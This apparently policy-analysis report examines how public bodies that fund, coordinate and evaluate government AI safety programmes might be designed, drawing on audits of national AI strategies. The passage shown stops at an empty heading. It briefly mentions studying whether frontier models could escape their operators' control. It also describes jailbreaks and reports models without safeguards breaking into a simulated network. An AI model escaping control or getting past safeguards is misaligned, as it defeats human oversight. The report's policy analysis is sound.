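# Permanent public bodies that fund, coordinate and evaluate government AI safety programmes: how to design them

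## What these bodies are and what they do

Several governments run public bodies that study what advanced AI systems can do, how they might cause harm, and how to make that harm less likely. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and other governments followed within months. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an international network now has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

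These bodies concentrate on "frontier" models, the most capable current general-purpose AI systems. They study whether these systems could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether they could escape their operators' control. The British AI Security Institute describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of these risks. Such a body is usually part of an AI safety programme, a set of publicly funded measures to reduce harm from AI: testing models, paying for research, writing technical standards and collecting incident reports.

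*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the bodies when most were less than a year old, as did *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a brief from the think tank CFG. Canada opened its institute shortly afterwards, in November 2024.

| Body | Founded | Parent department | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Testing models before and after release; safety research; research grants |
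| US centre (now CAISSI) | 2023 | Department of Commerce, through its standards agency, NIST | Testing models, mainly for national security risks; guidance and standards |
| AI Office | 2024 | European Commission, Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology | Enforcing the EU AI Act for general-purpose models; codes of practice; testing |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Safety research; testing |
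| Japan AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, through its Information-technology Promotion Agency | Studying test methods; guidelines and standards |

The US centre has had three names. The second has the same initials (CAISI) as the Canadian AI Safety Institute, so using the Canadian institute's full name avoids confusion. The bodies' tasks are less clear than the table suggests. Araujo and colleagues write that Japan's institute announced it would do no research and development of its own, but CFG lists R&D as the institute's only role.

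### Funding, coordinating, evaluating

A permanent body can pay for safety work that others do, get ministries and agencies to act together, and evaluate safety programmes.

These bodies fund work by awarding grants. UK AISI, for instance, launched the Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants programme. An official on a programme like this writes a call for proposals and finds experts to judge the applications. The result is a signed agreement that states who gets how much money, for what work, and by when.

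Good coordination produces a plan that several agencies have agreed to follow. In February 2026, CAISI's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out such a plan. AI agents are systems that can work alone for hours, writing code or managing someone's email, and more than one part of the US government has a stake in how they behave. CAISI took on the consultation about agents' security, with a March deadline, and a sister laboratory at NIST took on the question of how an agent proves its identity and permissions, with an April deadline. Without the plan, two offices might well have asked the same companies the same questions. The National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, was also to be a partner.

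Coordination can also go badly inside a single government. In October 2026 the White House was planning to move three of the US centre's senior officials into its own offices, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the move.

For these bodies, evaluation mostly means testing AI models. On 1 December 2026 UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that its staff had spent five months building. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours with no human help. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in every completed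 run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, therefore warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He still used it to press organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days. The testers thus report a finding and its limits, which another agency can turn into advice. Some findings go directly to the Prime Minister, whose office published a letter to him from the AI Security Institute (2026) on 30 November.

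### Two meanings of "evaluation"

Zero Energy is an example of model evaluation, which means testing an AI system to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Programme evaluation, by contrast, is a systematic study of whether a public programme did what it set out to do and what it achieved. One part of it, implementation evaluation, examines whether officials carried out the planned measures on time and as designed. A delivery failure occurs when they did not, or when a measure arrived in a form that could not work.

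Evaluating a model requires machine-learning engineers, computing power and access to the model, while evaluating a programme requires the original plan, the spending records, interviews with staff and grant-holders, and enough independence from the body to report bad news. Programme evaluators often work for a state's independent auditor of public spending, such as the National Audit Office in Britain or the Government Accountability Office in the United States. Testing models does not trigger a programme evaluation, so a body can run excellent tests for years without one unless someone outside decides to do it or a rule requires it.

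Most public evidence of how well these bodies perform comes from the bodies themselves. In May 2026 the US centre, then called CAISI, announced that it had completed more than 40 model evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It also said its agreements with AI companies were "driving voluntary product improvements", but did not say how many or give an example.

The British case is fuller but has a similar weakness. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call UK AISI "highly effective" because it found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, safety organisations around the world adopted its testing tools, and it drew technical talent into government at lower pay than companies offer. They cite the parent department's annual report for the vulnerabilities, the institute's own blog for the tools, and the Civil Service Commission,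 a separate body, for recruitment. The claims may all be right, but nobody in this account compared the results with a plan or asked what would have happened without the institute.

The bodies' published guidance is also about testing models. In July 2026 the international network finished its first joint document on good practice in AI evaluation. In November the US centre asked for comments on a draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, and "SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's new official term for AI. Neither document would help an auditor decide whether the money for the tests was well spent.

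### From a grant to a repaired flaw

Programme evaluators usually break a programme into a chain of inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes. A standing body might, for example, give a university team a grant to build a tool that searches for "jailbreaks", which are ways of phrasing a dangerous request so that a model helps with something it would otherwise refuse.

The inputs are the grant, the official's time, and permission to test a company's model. The activities are writing the tool and running it. The outputs are the finished tool and a report to the company describing a jailbreak that works. The outcome is that the company changes its model and the jailbreak stops working. There may later be a larger outcome, such as a criminal trying the jailbreak and failing, but that is very hard to observe.

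Any step in the chain can fail. The money may arrive after the team's best programmer has taken another job, the tool may work only on last year's models, or the company may read the report and do nothing. An implementation evaluation would reveal the late money and probably the outdated tool, since it follows the chain as far as the outputs. But a programme could still receive the highest rating even if companies ignored its reports.

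Outcomes are harder to evaluate, because an AI company might have repaired a flaw even without the grant. Its own testers might have found the same jailbreak a week later. To judge whether the grant led to the repair, an evaluator would want the dates of the report and the repair, and the company's internal log of known flaws. The company holds most of this information and has few reasons to share it.

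"Dozens of vulnerabilities identified" is therefore a count of outputs. The corresponding outcome would be the number that companies repaired because of the institute. The release of Inspect, UK AISI's free software for running model tests, was also an output. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe its use by several other national institutes and independent evaluators. That is a real but modest outcome, since other people changed how they work, but it doesn't establish whether any model is safer as a result. The Zero Energy finding and the advice that followed it are also outputs, and there is no outcome until some organisation starts repairing its systems in hours.

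### Task forces, committees and regulators

A standing body is a public organisation without an end date. A task force has an end date, which makes it badly suited to work that has to start again with each new model, such as testing. The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced in October 2026, has 120 days to recommend how the US government should respond to fast-moving AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. That may be long enough to write recommendations, but UK AISI needed longer to build its Zero Energy test. A model solved the test the first time it was used, so the testers now need a harder one.

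A task force can become a permanent body, though. The Super Intelligence Force's charter allows it to be extended or its work to be transferred elsewhere. UK AISI grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which began work in April 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026).

An advisory committee may last for decades, but its members normally have other jobs, meet occasionally, and give opinions. It does not run a laboratory or award grants. Standing bodies often have an advisory committee as well as staff. For example, CFG notes that the British institute recruited the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to its advisory board in its first months.

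A regulator can give orders and punish those who disobey. The AI Office is a regulator because it enforces the EU AI Act, although it also tests models and represents the EU in the institutes' network. The British, American and Japanese institutes started without such powers. They cannot impose a penalty or make a company pause a release, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026). In June 2026 the US government told OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6. Hashim wrote in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that the decision reportedly came from two White House offices, not from the centre that tests models.

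### The "first wave" and what came after

The usual description of these institutes comes from Araujo and colleagues, who in October 2024 grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" with a common design. All three dealt only with the safety of advanced models. They were part of government, which probably helped them negotiate access to companies' models. They relied on technical specialists and did not regulate.

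The study sorted the institutes' work into research, standards and cooperation, all of which involved model evaluation. Researchers devised tests, standards work turned those tests into common procedures, and cooperation gave governments and companies a shared language for the results. Much of this was still only planned, and only the British institute had published substantial work on actual evaluations.

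According to the study, some critics thought the institutes' focus on safety tests neglected bias and fairness, while others thought it would hurt innovation. Critics also said that the institutes might duplicate the work of existing standards organisations, and that they depended on good relations with the companies they were supposed to examine.

This picture includes little about funding or coordination across ministries, two of the three tasks above. Grants appear as one way to build up a research field, and "cooperation" mostly means working with other countries, companies and academics. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with a similar emphasis. The discussion there was mainly about institutes as coordinators of third parties, though it also covered their dealings with regulators.

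Araujo and colleagues saw an advantage in the gap. They thought the institutes stayed quick partly because governments kept them away from duties such as deciding budget allocations, where fairness and openness require a lot of procedure. If that is right, a body that hands out large grants and settles disputes between ministries takes on the procedure that the first institutes avoided. Cavanaugh and Camilleri make a related point two years later, when they advise UK AISI against becoming a research funder because this could overstretch its technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset. The argument deserves weight, but it rests on observation of three very young institutes, which no one had compared with a body that did all three jobs.

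Since 2024, the British and American institutes have dropped "safety" from their names, and observers disagree about how their work has changed. The OECD describes the British mandate as broader than before because it now includes AI-enabled cyberattacks and hostile uses of AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes it as narrower, a turn to national security that pushed out the concerns of civil society. Both descriptions could be accurate if the institute took on more security work while dropping other concerns. In the United States, NIST also renamed the consortium of outside organisations set up around its safety institute and widened its focus to measurement, adoption and innovation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*.

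The testing has grown. The US centre had published no account of its evaluations when Araujo and colleagues wrote, but within two years it had completed more than 40. techUK's *Budget Bytes* reports that the British government promised UK AISI another £120 million in its autumn 2026 Budget.

The international network's record is more mixed. In April 2026 *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* called its coordinating role "increasingly nominal", partly because the United States had withdrawn from joint testing. Three months later the network, which had dropped "Safety" from its name, finished its joint guidance with the United States still listed as a member. That suggests its role is not entirely nominal, although agreeing on good practice requires much less of a government than sharing tests of unreleased models.

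Access to those models now also depends on relations between governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked AI companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. UK AISI had no legal power to demand the models. Access returned after 17 days, and *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) dates the end of the block to 11 October. The block came from an allied government's request, whereas Araujo and colleagues had worried in 2024 that companies would tire of the scrutiny and stop cooperating.

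## What evaluations of national AI strategies found

A public programme can fail because the idea behind it was wrong or because officials didn't carry out the plan. The grant for a tool that searches for jailbreaks could fail either way. If the tool works and companies repair every flaw it finds, but criminals switch to models without safeguards, the idea was wrong. If the money arrives two years late and the team has broken up, the plan wasn't carried out, and nobody has learned whether the idea was good.

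If a programme fails because the idea behind it was bad, the government should change or end it. If the programme fails because the government didn't deliver it, the government may need a faster way to buy equipment, or someone with the authority to settle disputes between ministries. Ending the programme in that case would mean giving up on an idea that was never tried.

Most national AI strategies aim to promote AI by attracting investment, training specialists, and getting companies and ministries to use it. Evaluators and auditors in Canada, Europe and Israel have published findings on these strategies since 2024.

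### A target met while the gap doubled

The European Commission's 2018 plan to make Europe a world leader in AI set a target of €20 billion in total public and private investment for 2018–2020, then €20 billion a year. Investment beat the first target, but the gap between American and European investment more than doubled over the same period, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024). Meeting the target therefore did not mean that Europe was catching up.

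The Commission had no documented assessment to justify the target and had not specified how to measure it. The problem was almost entirely a wrong idea, but the Commission also left the target unchanged when it revised the plan in 2021, although it later had newer estimates of investment elsewhere.

An EU investment scheme for AI and blockchain companies is harder to classify because it did pay out its money. Its instructions to fund managers did not make clear what counted as AI. Of the 20 funded companies that the auditors checked, about 60% did not demonstrate any breakthrough in AI, and about half were based outside the EU. This was a delivery failure because officials carried out the scheme in a form that could not achieve its purpose.

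The auditors worked from documents, a survey of 27 national authorities (20 replied), interviews with three of those authorities, and samples of 10 finished research projects and 20 investments. Most of their evidence ends in 2023, before the EU AI Act became law.

Auditors report failed delivery far more often than wrong ideas, partly because failed delivery is easier to find. An auditor can show that a project is late by comparing its progress with the plan, but showing that an idea was wrong requires a finished programme and an estimate of what would have happened without it. Few of the programmes below were finished.

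### Paying other organisations to deliver

A standing body that awards grants depends on other organisations to do the work. Canada has used this approach on a large scale in its Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which began in 2017 and entered a second phase with C$443.8 million for 2021–31. The responsible ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), runs most of the strategy through agreements with intermediaries, which train people, pay researchers, buy computers and subsidise companies' AI projects. The intermediaries include three AI institutes, five industry clusters and CIFAR, a research organisation that funds more than 100 academic chairs in AI.

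ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) contains 12 findings and 3 recommendations. The ministry's own audit and evaluation branch wrote it, using documents, performance data, four case studies, five surveys and 38 interviews. Six interviewees were ISED managers, and the other 32 ran funded organisations, held CIFAR chairs or sat on related committees. Survey response rates ranged from 20% to 60%. Almost everyone thought public funding was important, which is unsurprising because the surveys went to people who had benefited from it.

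The evaluators judged the funding model efficient. All five clusters matched public money with industry money, as required, and the institutes raised about half their income outside the federal government. Overheads mostly stayed within limits, though three of the five clusters were above their 10% allowance at that stage. Using several smaller organisations let each one specialise and spread projects more evenly, but it also duplicated some work and cost more to oversee.

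The strategy's weak point was coordination between its parts, which was mostly informal. CIFAR had a mandate to coordinate research and talent but not the whole field, which confused some people in other parts of the strategy, and interviewees wanted ISED to do more itself. These complaints deserve some weight because the people who made them had good reasons to praise the programme.

The worst delays were in a project to buy computing capacity for AI researchers. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which supplies computing to universities, had C$40 million for it. The first of nine planned activities, a request for information from suppliers, was three months late. The other eight, including hiring the project's staff, ran about one to two years late. The alliance spent none of the roughly C$619,000 that the agreement provided for in 2022–23.

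Most of the delay came from purchasing, since there were many parties to consult and the equipment was scarce. The parties then had to agree on who would get time on the processors. The institutes wanted quick access, while the ministry and the alliance added steps to make allocation fair across the country. Interviewees said nobody had clearly explained these steps in advance or told them how long approvals would take.

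The people involved had seen the project as a stopgap. Before it was finished, demand from large language models had grown so much that the government announced another C$2 billion for computing in its 2024 budget. The evaluators recommended applying lessons from the project to that larger programme.

The plan also had a design flaw that better delivery would not have fixed. International work on responsible AI became much more important than the plan's designers expected, but the second phase had no money for it, so CIFAR and its partners paid for it out of other budgets. One of the three recommendations was to find specific support for this work, and the other two were about coordination.

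### Targets that were too easy, and targets that did not exist

Canada's programmes had plenty of indicators and beat their targets on many of them. The institutes recorded 907 engagements with outside organisations in 2024–25, against a target of 450 for 2026. CIFAR chairs supervised 310 graduates in 2023–24, against a target of 160. Both results were about double the target, and the institutes reached theirs early, so the targets were probably too easy.

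These are also counts of activity, and measures closer to the strategy's purpose looked worse. Canada aimed for second place in a Stanford index of national AI strength but fell to third. Its share of the world's most elite AI researchers dropped from 10% in 2019 to 3% in 2022, because other countries' numbers grew faster. This doesn't prove the chairs were a bad idea, because the second phase had barely begun by 2022 and Canada might have lost even more people without them.

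The evaluators asked recipients what the funding had changed. Of the CIFAR chairs who replied, 42% said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's support. Among the companies in the clusters, 38% said they would not have gone ahead with their projects without the funding. Recipients who hope for more funding have an obvious reason to answer this way. Project reports predicted 562 new jobs by 2025–26, but the evaluators' survey implied about 162 so far. The evaluators thought delays were the likely reason for the gap.

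ISED made no separate finding or recommendation on performance measurement. Its evaluators noted gaps in the reporting of indicators and finances, but found most of the missing information elsewhere. They acknowledged that their work was limited because many projects were too new to judge by their outcomes, and because the number of other federal AI programmes made it hard to tell which programme had caused which results.

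Apart from the investment total, the EU's 2018 and 2021 plans set no performance targets. The Commission had intended to publish regular indicators on areas such as start-ups, jobs and patents, but never established them. Its research service had a mandate to supply data only for 2019–2021, so there were no comparable figures for 2022 and 2023.

The Commission had also planned annual reviews but did not carry them out. It wrote one internal report in 2022, which covered some of its own actions and none of its recommendations to national governments. Even this partial review revealed several delays. The European Court of Auditors concluded that these gaps had weakened the plans' credibility and accountability.

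EU ministers responded in November 2024 with the Council of the European Union's *European Court of Auditors Special Report No 08/2024* (2024). The Council agreed that AI research needed measurable targets and indicators, but did not want them to put extra burdens on grant-holders, member states or the bodies running the programmes. Collecting the data does take work, but this concern also gives anyone who dislikes reporting a reason to delay.

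During the audit, the Commission was planning a study with the OECD on progress under the 2021 plan. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* appears to be the result. It draws on a survey and interviews with policymakers in 2024. Nearly all member states had an AI strategy by then. Some monitored theirs with a proper set of indicators, while others relied on general measures of digital progress. Few had commissioned an external evaluation or reported regularly to the public.

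The OECD recommended common EU indicators, which the Commission had first planned in 2018. It also found that EU programmes still lacked labels to show how much of their spending went to AI. The auditors had asked for such labels across the EU budget when only the main research programme had them. Neither the OECD's summary nor the Council's response shows how many of the auditors' recommendations the Commission has carried out.

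### Strategies without an owner

In 2019 Lithuania became the second EU country to write an AI strategy, but the government never adopted it, so its effectiveness was never tested. The National Audit Office of Lithuania's *Management of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2025) found that the planning documents for 2021–2030 contained no objectives, funding sources or assigned responsibilities for AI in the public sector.

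The Lithuanian auditors surveyed 163 public bodies and looked more closely at 22 that had AI projects. Nine of the 22 had put nobody in charge of the projects. Thirteen of the country's 14 ministries answered a question about monitoring, and all 13 said they collected no data on the AI in the systems they managed. A new coordinating body in Lithuania would therefore have had to start by finding out what AI public bodies had.

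Israel had a national AI programme and money for it, but an audit by the State Comptroller, the country's supreme auditor, found that only a partial plan existed, progress was slow, and no agency was responsible for coordinating the ministries (CTech, *Comptroller flags gaps in Israel's national AI program*). The Comptroller also noted that Israel had fallen in international rankings, including from fifth to ninth place in one AI index. Rankings are weak evidence of delivery, however, because a country can fall when others improve, and this index had grown from 62 countries to 83.

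The forum that runs the programme rejected the findings, saying it had shown the Comptroller's staff everything it had done but that their conclusions included little of it. The government had allocated one billion shekels, and the programme had reportedly exceeded several of its goals. A former minister, by contrast, said she had launched a full programme in 2022, but that after a change of government it received too little money and nobody carried it out.

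A lead agency might have helped if ministries were failing to coordinate, but if a new government simply lost interest, an agency without legal protection or secure funding could have lost support too. Israel later ordered the creation of a national AI headquarters in the Prime Minister's Office. By the time the Comptroller completed another audit, the country still had no approved long-term plan, according to The Jerusalem Post.

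Between May 2024 and December 2025, 12 supreme audit institutions examined their governments' readiness for AI, using a shared list of more than 92 questions on nine topics. EUROSAI, the European organisation of these institutions, combined the results in its *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026). About 90% of the countries that answered had given a specific authority responsibility for AI in the public sector. Yet half of the 12 countries named governance and coordination as a barrier, which suggests that formal responsibility doesn't settle who can make a ministry act.

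Each percentage in this audit is based on between 5 and 12 answers, so a single country can move a figure by 8 to 20 points. The categories are also loose, since a chart puts seven countries (58%) in the group with dedicated AI strategies, while the text lists six with approved strategies and a seventh, Albania, that was still drafting one.

Ownership was weak at EU level. The only group coordinating the EU's AI plans was a committee of national experts without terms of reference or a strong mandate. It did not coordinate the research agenda, although research received the most public support. The EU ended up paying for three uncoordinated projects to classify types of AI. The European Court of Auditors contrasted the committee with a permanent American one that had specific terms of reference, but did not test whether the American committee produced better results.

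### Money that is missing, hidden or late

Fewer than half of EU member states have a dedicated budget for their AI strategy, according to the OECD. The parallel audit found that 5 of 11 countries had one. Most of the others pay for AI out of wider digital budgets, ministries' ordinary funds or EU grants, so it is hard to check whether their spending matches the strategy.

Five countries in the parallel audit itemised their spending. Computing equipment often took the largest share, including 49% in one case, and regulation and governance were usually among the smaller items. Computers are expensive, so a small share for oversight doesn't prove neglect, but it suggests that a safety body could easily be overlooked in a general AI budget.

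Individual public bodies often have no money set aside for AI. The Israeli Comptroller questioned 70 leading bodies, including ministries, hospitals and large municipalities. The Jerusalem Post reports that 58% had no dedicated budget for AI projects in the years examined, and only 18% had adopted a strategy or policy for using AI. About 80% said a dedicated budget was the support they needed most. Public bodies tend to give auditors this answer, so the figure for actual budgets is more informative.

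The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2025) found that 37 of the 48 organisations that replied to its survey had no strategy or action plan for AI. Estonia does have a national AI strategy, with about €60 million planned for 2024–2026. But much of the money for building AI systems comes from EU grants, most of which cannot pay for upgrades or maintenance, so an agency can build a system and then have no money to keep it running.

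Funding can also arrive late. In 2021–2022 the EU spent €1.4 billion on AI research and innovation, €0.6 billion less than its target, mainly because its new research programme became law only in April 2021 and officials signed very few AI grants that year. The 2018 plan had also envisaged €1.5 billion for facilities to test new AI products in realistic conditions, but by the time of the audit the Commission had committed about €111 million. The first four facilities opened in 2023 but needed more than a year of construction before they could work fully.

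### Pilots that stay pilots

The 70 Israeli bodies reported 144 AI projects. Of these, 68% were still in development or at the pilot stage and 32% were in use. These figures cover a single point in time and may only mean that many projects were new. To show that pilots fail to grow, an auditor would have to follow the same projects for several years.

The Estonian evidence is better because some of the projects are older. A ministry kept a public list of more than 130 AI systems made in or with the public sector. Officials had not updated it for two or three years, many of the systems on it were no longer in use, and experts doubted that some of them were AI. The National Audit Office of Estonia found only about 30 systems in its own survey, most of them still in testing. The two numbers are not directly comparable because they cover different organisations, but the ministry's list made the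 programme look much more successful than it was.

Lithuania had a similar problem. The ministry's examples of good practice were either prototypes that had received publicity or projects it had judged by expected rather than measured improvements.

Ending a pilot can also be a good result. Seven Estonian organisations dropped planned systems because they lacked money and skills, which is a failure of delivery. Two others reported imprecise models or failed attempts at development, and in some cases ordinary automation turned out to be cheaper. Those ideas were wrong, and the organisations found out before spending more on them. Evaluators who count every abandoned pilot as a failure will push officials to continue bad ones.

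### How common each failure is

The table sorts these findings by type of failure. "Clear" means auditors reported the failure for the whole programme or for most of the bodies they examined. "Partial" means it affected one part of the programme or only some of the countries or bodies. A dash means it was not among the main findings.

| Findings on | No owner | No money attached | No indicators or monitoring | Pilots that do not grow | Late delivery |
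|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (ISED) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| EU plans (European Court of Auditors) | Clear | Clear | Clear | Partial | Clear |
| EU member states (OECD) | – | Clear | Clear | – | – |
| 12 countries (EUROSAI) | Partial | Clear | Partial | Partial | – |
| Lithuania (National Audit Office of Lithuania) | Clear | Clear | Clear | Partial | Partial |
| Estonia (National Audit Office of Estonia) | – | Clear | Clear | Clear | Partial |
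| Israel (CTech and The Jerusalem Post) | Clear | Clear | Partial | Clear | Clear |

Missing or untraceable money is the most common failure, clear in six of the seven rows and partial in the other. Weak measurement is clear in four rows and partial in the other three. The lack of an owner is clear in three rows and partial in two. Pilots that do not grow are clear in two rows, with some sign of them in four others. Late delivery appears in five rows.

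Some of these entries depend on judgement. Canada's entry under money, for example, covers only international work, since the rest of the strategy had a budget and parts of it spent too slowly. The rows also overlap, because Estonia, Lithuania and Israel all took part in the parallel audit, and the Court of Auditors and the OECD both studied the EU's plans. There are closer to three independent bodies of evidence than seven. But Canadian evaluators, working separately, found the same trouble with coordination as the Europeans did, which makes it less likely that the pattern comes from one group of auditors copying each other's questions.

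### Do the findings apply to safety programmes?

None of these evaluations and audits examined an AI safety programme. The nine topics of the parallel audit included information security and regulation, but not the testing of advanced models. The Canadian evaluators left out the strategy's work on AI standards, probably the part closest to safety, because a state-owned corporation runs it. The standards work had C$8.6 million, about 2% of the strategy's total. The evaluators' list of other federal AI programmes also omits the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which opened during the period they studied.

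The strategies contained some safety measures, but these had the same problems as the other measures. The EU published ethical guidelines for AI in 2019. They were not binding on member states or on the Commission's own spending, and no institution was responsible for making sure people applied them consistently. The European Court of Auditors therefore could not establish that the 2018 plan had made AI more trustworthy. Also in 2019, an expert group recommended that member states coordinate their enforcement of existing rules on AI. The 2021 plan mentioned this proposal, but the Commission did not carry it out.

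National audits found similar gaps between principle and practice. In Lithuania, 18 of the 22 bodies with AI projects did not assess the risks, and none had a plan to reduce them. The bodies said that the risks mattered but that they had no method for managing them. In the parallel audit, every country had a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines. EUROSAI found that ethics often remained a set of principles without consistent checks. These findings suggest that safety work could also fail in delivery, although they concern ordinary government software, which is very different from testing whether a frontier model can break into a network.

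Several of the causes should also affect safety programmes, because they have little to do with a programme's purpose. A safety body that buys processors will face the same equipment shortages and queue of approvals as Canada's researchers. Two years is a very long wait for someone who tests AI models, since the models will have changed several times by then. A new fund that needs legislation before it can pay anyone may do almost nothing in its first year, as happened in the EU. Ministries that fund safety research without a shared list of projects can easily pay for the same study more than once.

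The maintenance problem Estonia had may be even worse in safety work. A tax office chatbot can stay useful for years with modest repairs, but a test of dangerous capabilities may need replacing as soon as a model passes it, as Zero Energy did. A grant that pays for building tests but not for replacing them will leave the body with tests that every new model can solve.

Other findings apply poorly to AI safety bodies. The figures on how many public bodies lack a strategy or budget cover hospitals, ministries and councils that want to use AI in their own services, so they are weak evidence about a central laboratory with one main job. The figures on pilots are also of limited use, because a company subsidy or an office tool has to spread before it does much good, whereas a safety test may need to run only once if it finds a serious flaw and the developer repairs it.

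Canada's praise for matched funding could even be harmful advice for a body that tests companies' models, because money from those companies is a possible conflict of interest. In a programme that promotes AI, industry money is a sign that companies value the work.

Safety programmes can also fail because they cannot get access to the models, a problem these auditors had no reason to look for. Canadian companies wanted more training than the institutes could provide, but a developer has less reason to welcome a tester who may delay its next product. Without access, a safety body could achieve little even if it had an owner, a budget and excellent staff.

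The results of safety programmes will probably also be harder to measure. Promotion programmes can count companies using AI, new jobs and patents, yet most of the programmes above still struggled to measure their results well. Because the outcomes of safety work are so hard to observe, officials will be tempted to set targets for tests and reports instead, and Canada's experience suggests they would easily exceed them.

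## What happened to legal duties placed on government agencies

Most national AI strategies only state intentions, so a ministry can ignore them without breaking any rule, whereas laws and presidential orders bind officials. If the strategies failed mainly because they lacked legal force, agencies should have done much better when the law required them to act.

The United States is a good place to check this because its presidents and Congress have given federal agencies many duties on AI since 2019, and academics and auditors have followed up on many of them. Most of the duties concern how agencies use, buy and regulate AI. Hardly any concern testing frontier models, so the results are evidence about how agencies respond to instructions, and only indirectly about safety programmes.

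### Searching for 45 requirements

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) studied one statute and two executive orders, which are binding instructions from the US president to the government. The 2019 order aimed to keep the United States ahead in AI through research, technical standards and light regulation. The order of December 2020 set principles for trustworthy AI inside government. The AI in Government Act of 2020 aimed to give agencies guidance and resources.

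The researchers went through the three texts line by line and listed every action that a federal body had to take, 45 in all. Some had a deadline, such as a report due within 90 days. Others were definite but had no deadline, and the vaguest had neither a deadline nor a concrete result. In October and November 2022, the researchers searched official websites and publications for proof that agencies had taken each action. When a text was ambiguous, they gave the agencies the benefit of the doubt.

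| Law or order | Carried out | Not carried out | No proof either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI leadership order (2019) | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| Trustworthy AI order (2020) | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 12 (27%) | 7 (16%) | 26 (58%) |

The study reports percentages, and the counts above follow from them. (Its text puts the first total at 11, but 27% of 45 is 12. Its own table also seems to have the headings for success and failure the wrong way round.)

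The largest group is the 26 requirements without proof either way. Officials may have carried out many of these without telling anyone. A duty to take part in meetings between agencies, for instance, leaves little public evidence. The result is therefore a lower limit on what agencies did. For more than half of the duties, neither Congress nor the public could tell whether they had had any effect.

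The statute did worst, as officials met none of its four requirements with deadlines. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets government staffing rules, had to plan a new job category for AI specialists and then create it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management from within the White House, had to write guidance on buying and using AI, and agencies then had to publish plans to follow it. In both cases the second duty depended on the first. Six requirements are too few to show that statutes work worse than orders, but legal force alone clearly wasn't enough to make officials comply.

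### Which agencies complied

Two of the duties applied to many agencies at once, so Lawrence and colleagues could compare who had obeyed.

The 2019 order required agencies with the power to regulate AI to publish plans for doing so. A White House committee had to decide which agencies these were, and OMB had to explain what the plans should contain. OMB's guidance came about 16 months late and did not list the agencies. The researchers asked a member of the committee for the list, got no answer, and drew up their own list of 41. Only five had published a plan: the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency, and the US Agency for International Development.

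Even these five are not equal successes, which a count of published plans doesn't show. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan. The Department of Health and Human Services identified 11 laws that allowed it to regulate AI, 10 regulatory barriers to the use of AI, and four planned regulatory actions. It had already been working on its own AI strategy, which probably made the plan easy to write.

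The 2020 order required a much larger group of agencies to publish inventories of the AI they used. Of the 220 agencies and sub-agencies that the order might have covered, 76% had no inventory. Some of them may not have used any AI, but among 49 agencies where earlier research had found AI in use, 23 (47%) had no inventory. The existing inventories also had gaps. For example, Customs and Border Protection has a public website about its use of facial recognition on travellers, but the system was missing from its department's inventory.

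Lawrence and colleagues blame vague instructions and a lack of capacity, including too few technical specialists. The orders didn't specify whether a department should report for its sub-agencies, whether an agency without AI had to say so, or what counted as AI. The researchers inferred the lack of capacity, since they measured results and not staff numbers. They accept that other explanations are possible. For instance, President Trump signed the 2020 order after losing an election, and agencies may have expected it not to last.

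They also had few comparable studies from outside AI, so agencies may neglect other new duties just as often.

Lawrence and colleagues first released their findings in December 2022, and at least eight agencies then published an inventory or an explanation. All but one of these agencies came under a 1990 law that gives OMB more authority over their finances, which the researchers suggest shows that White House pressure matters. Agencies under that law also tend to be large, with more staff to do the work, so the evidence for this is suggestive at best. The timing suggests that naming the agencies that had missed a deadline had some effect, and it required few resources.

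### What auditors found with better access

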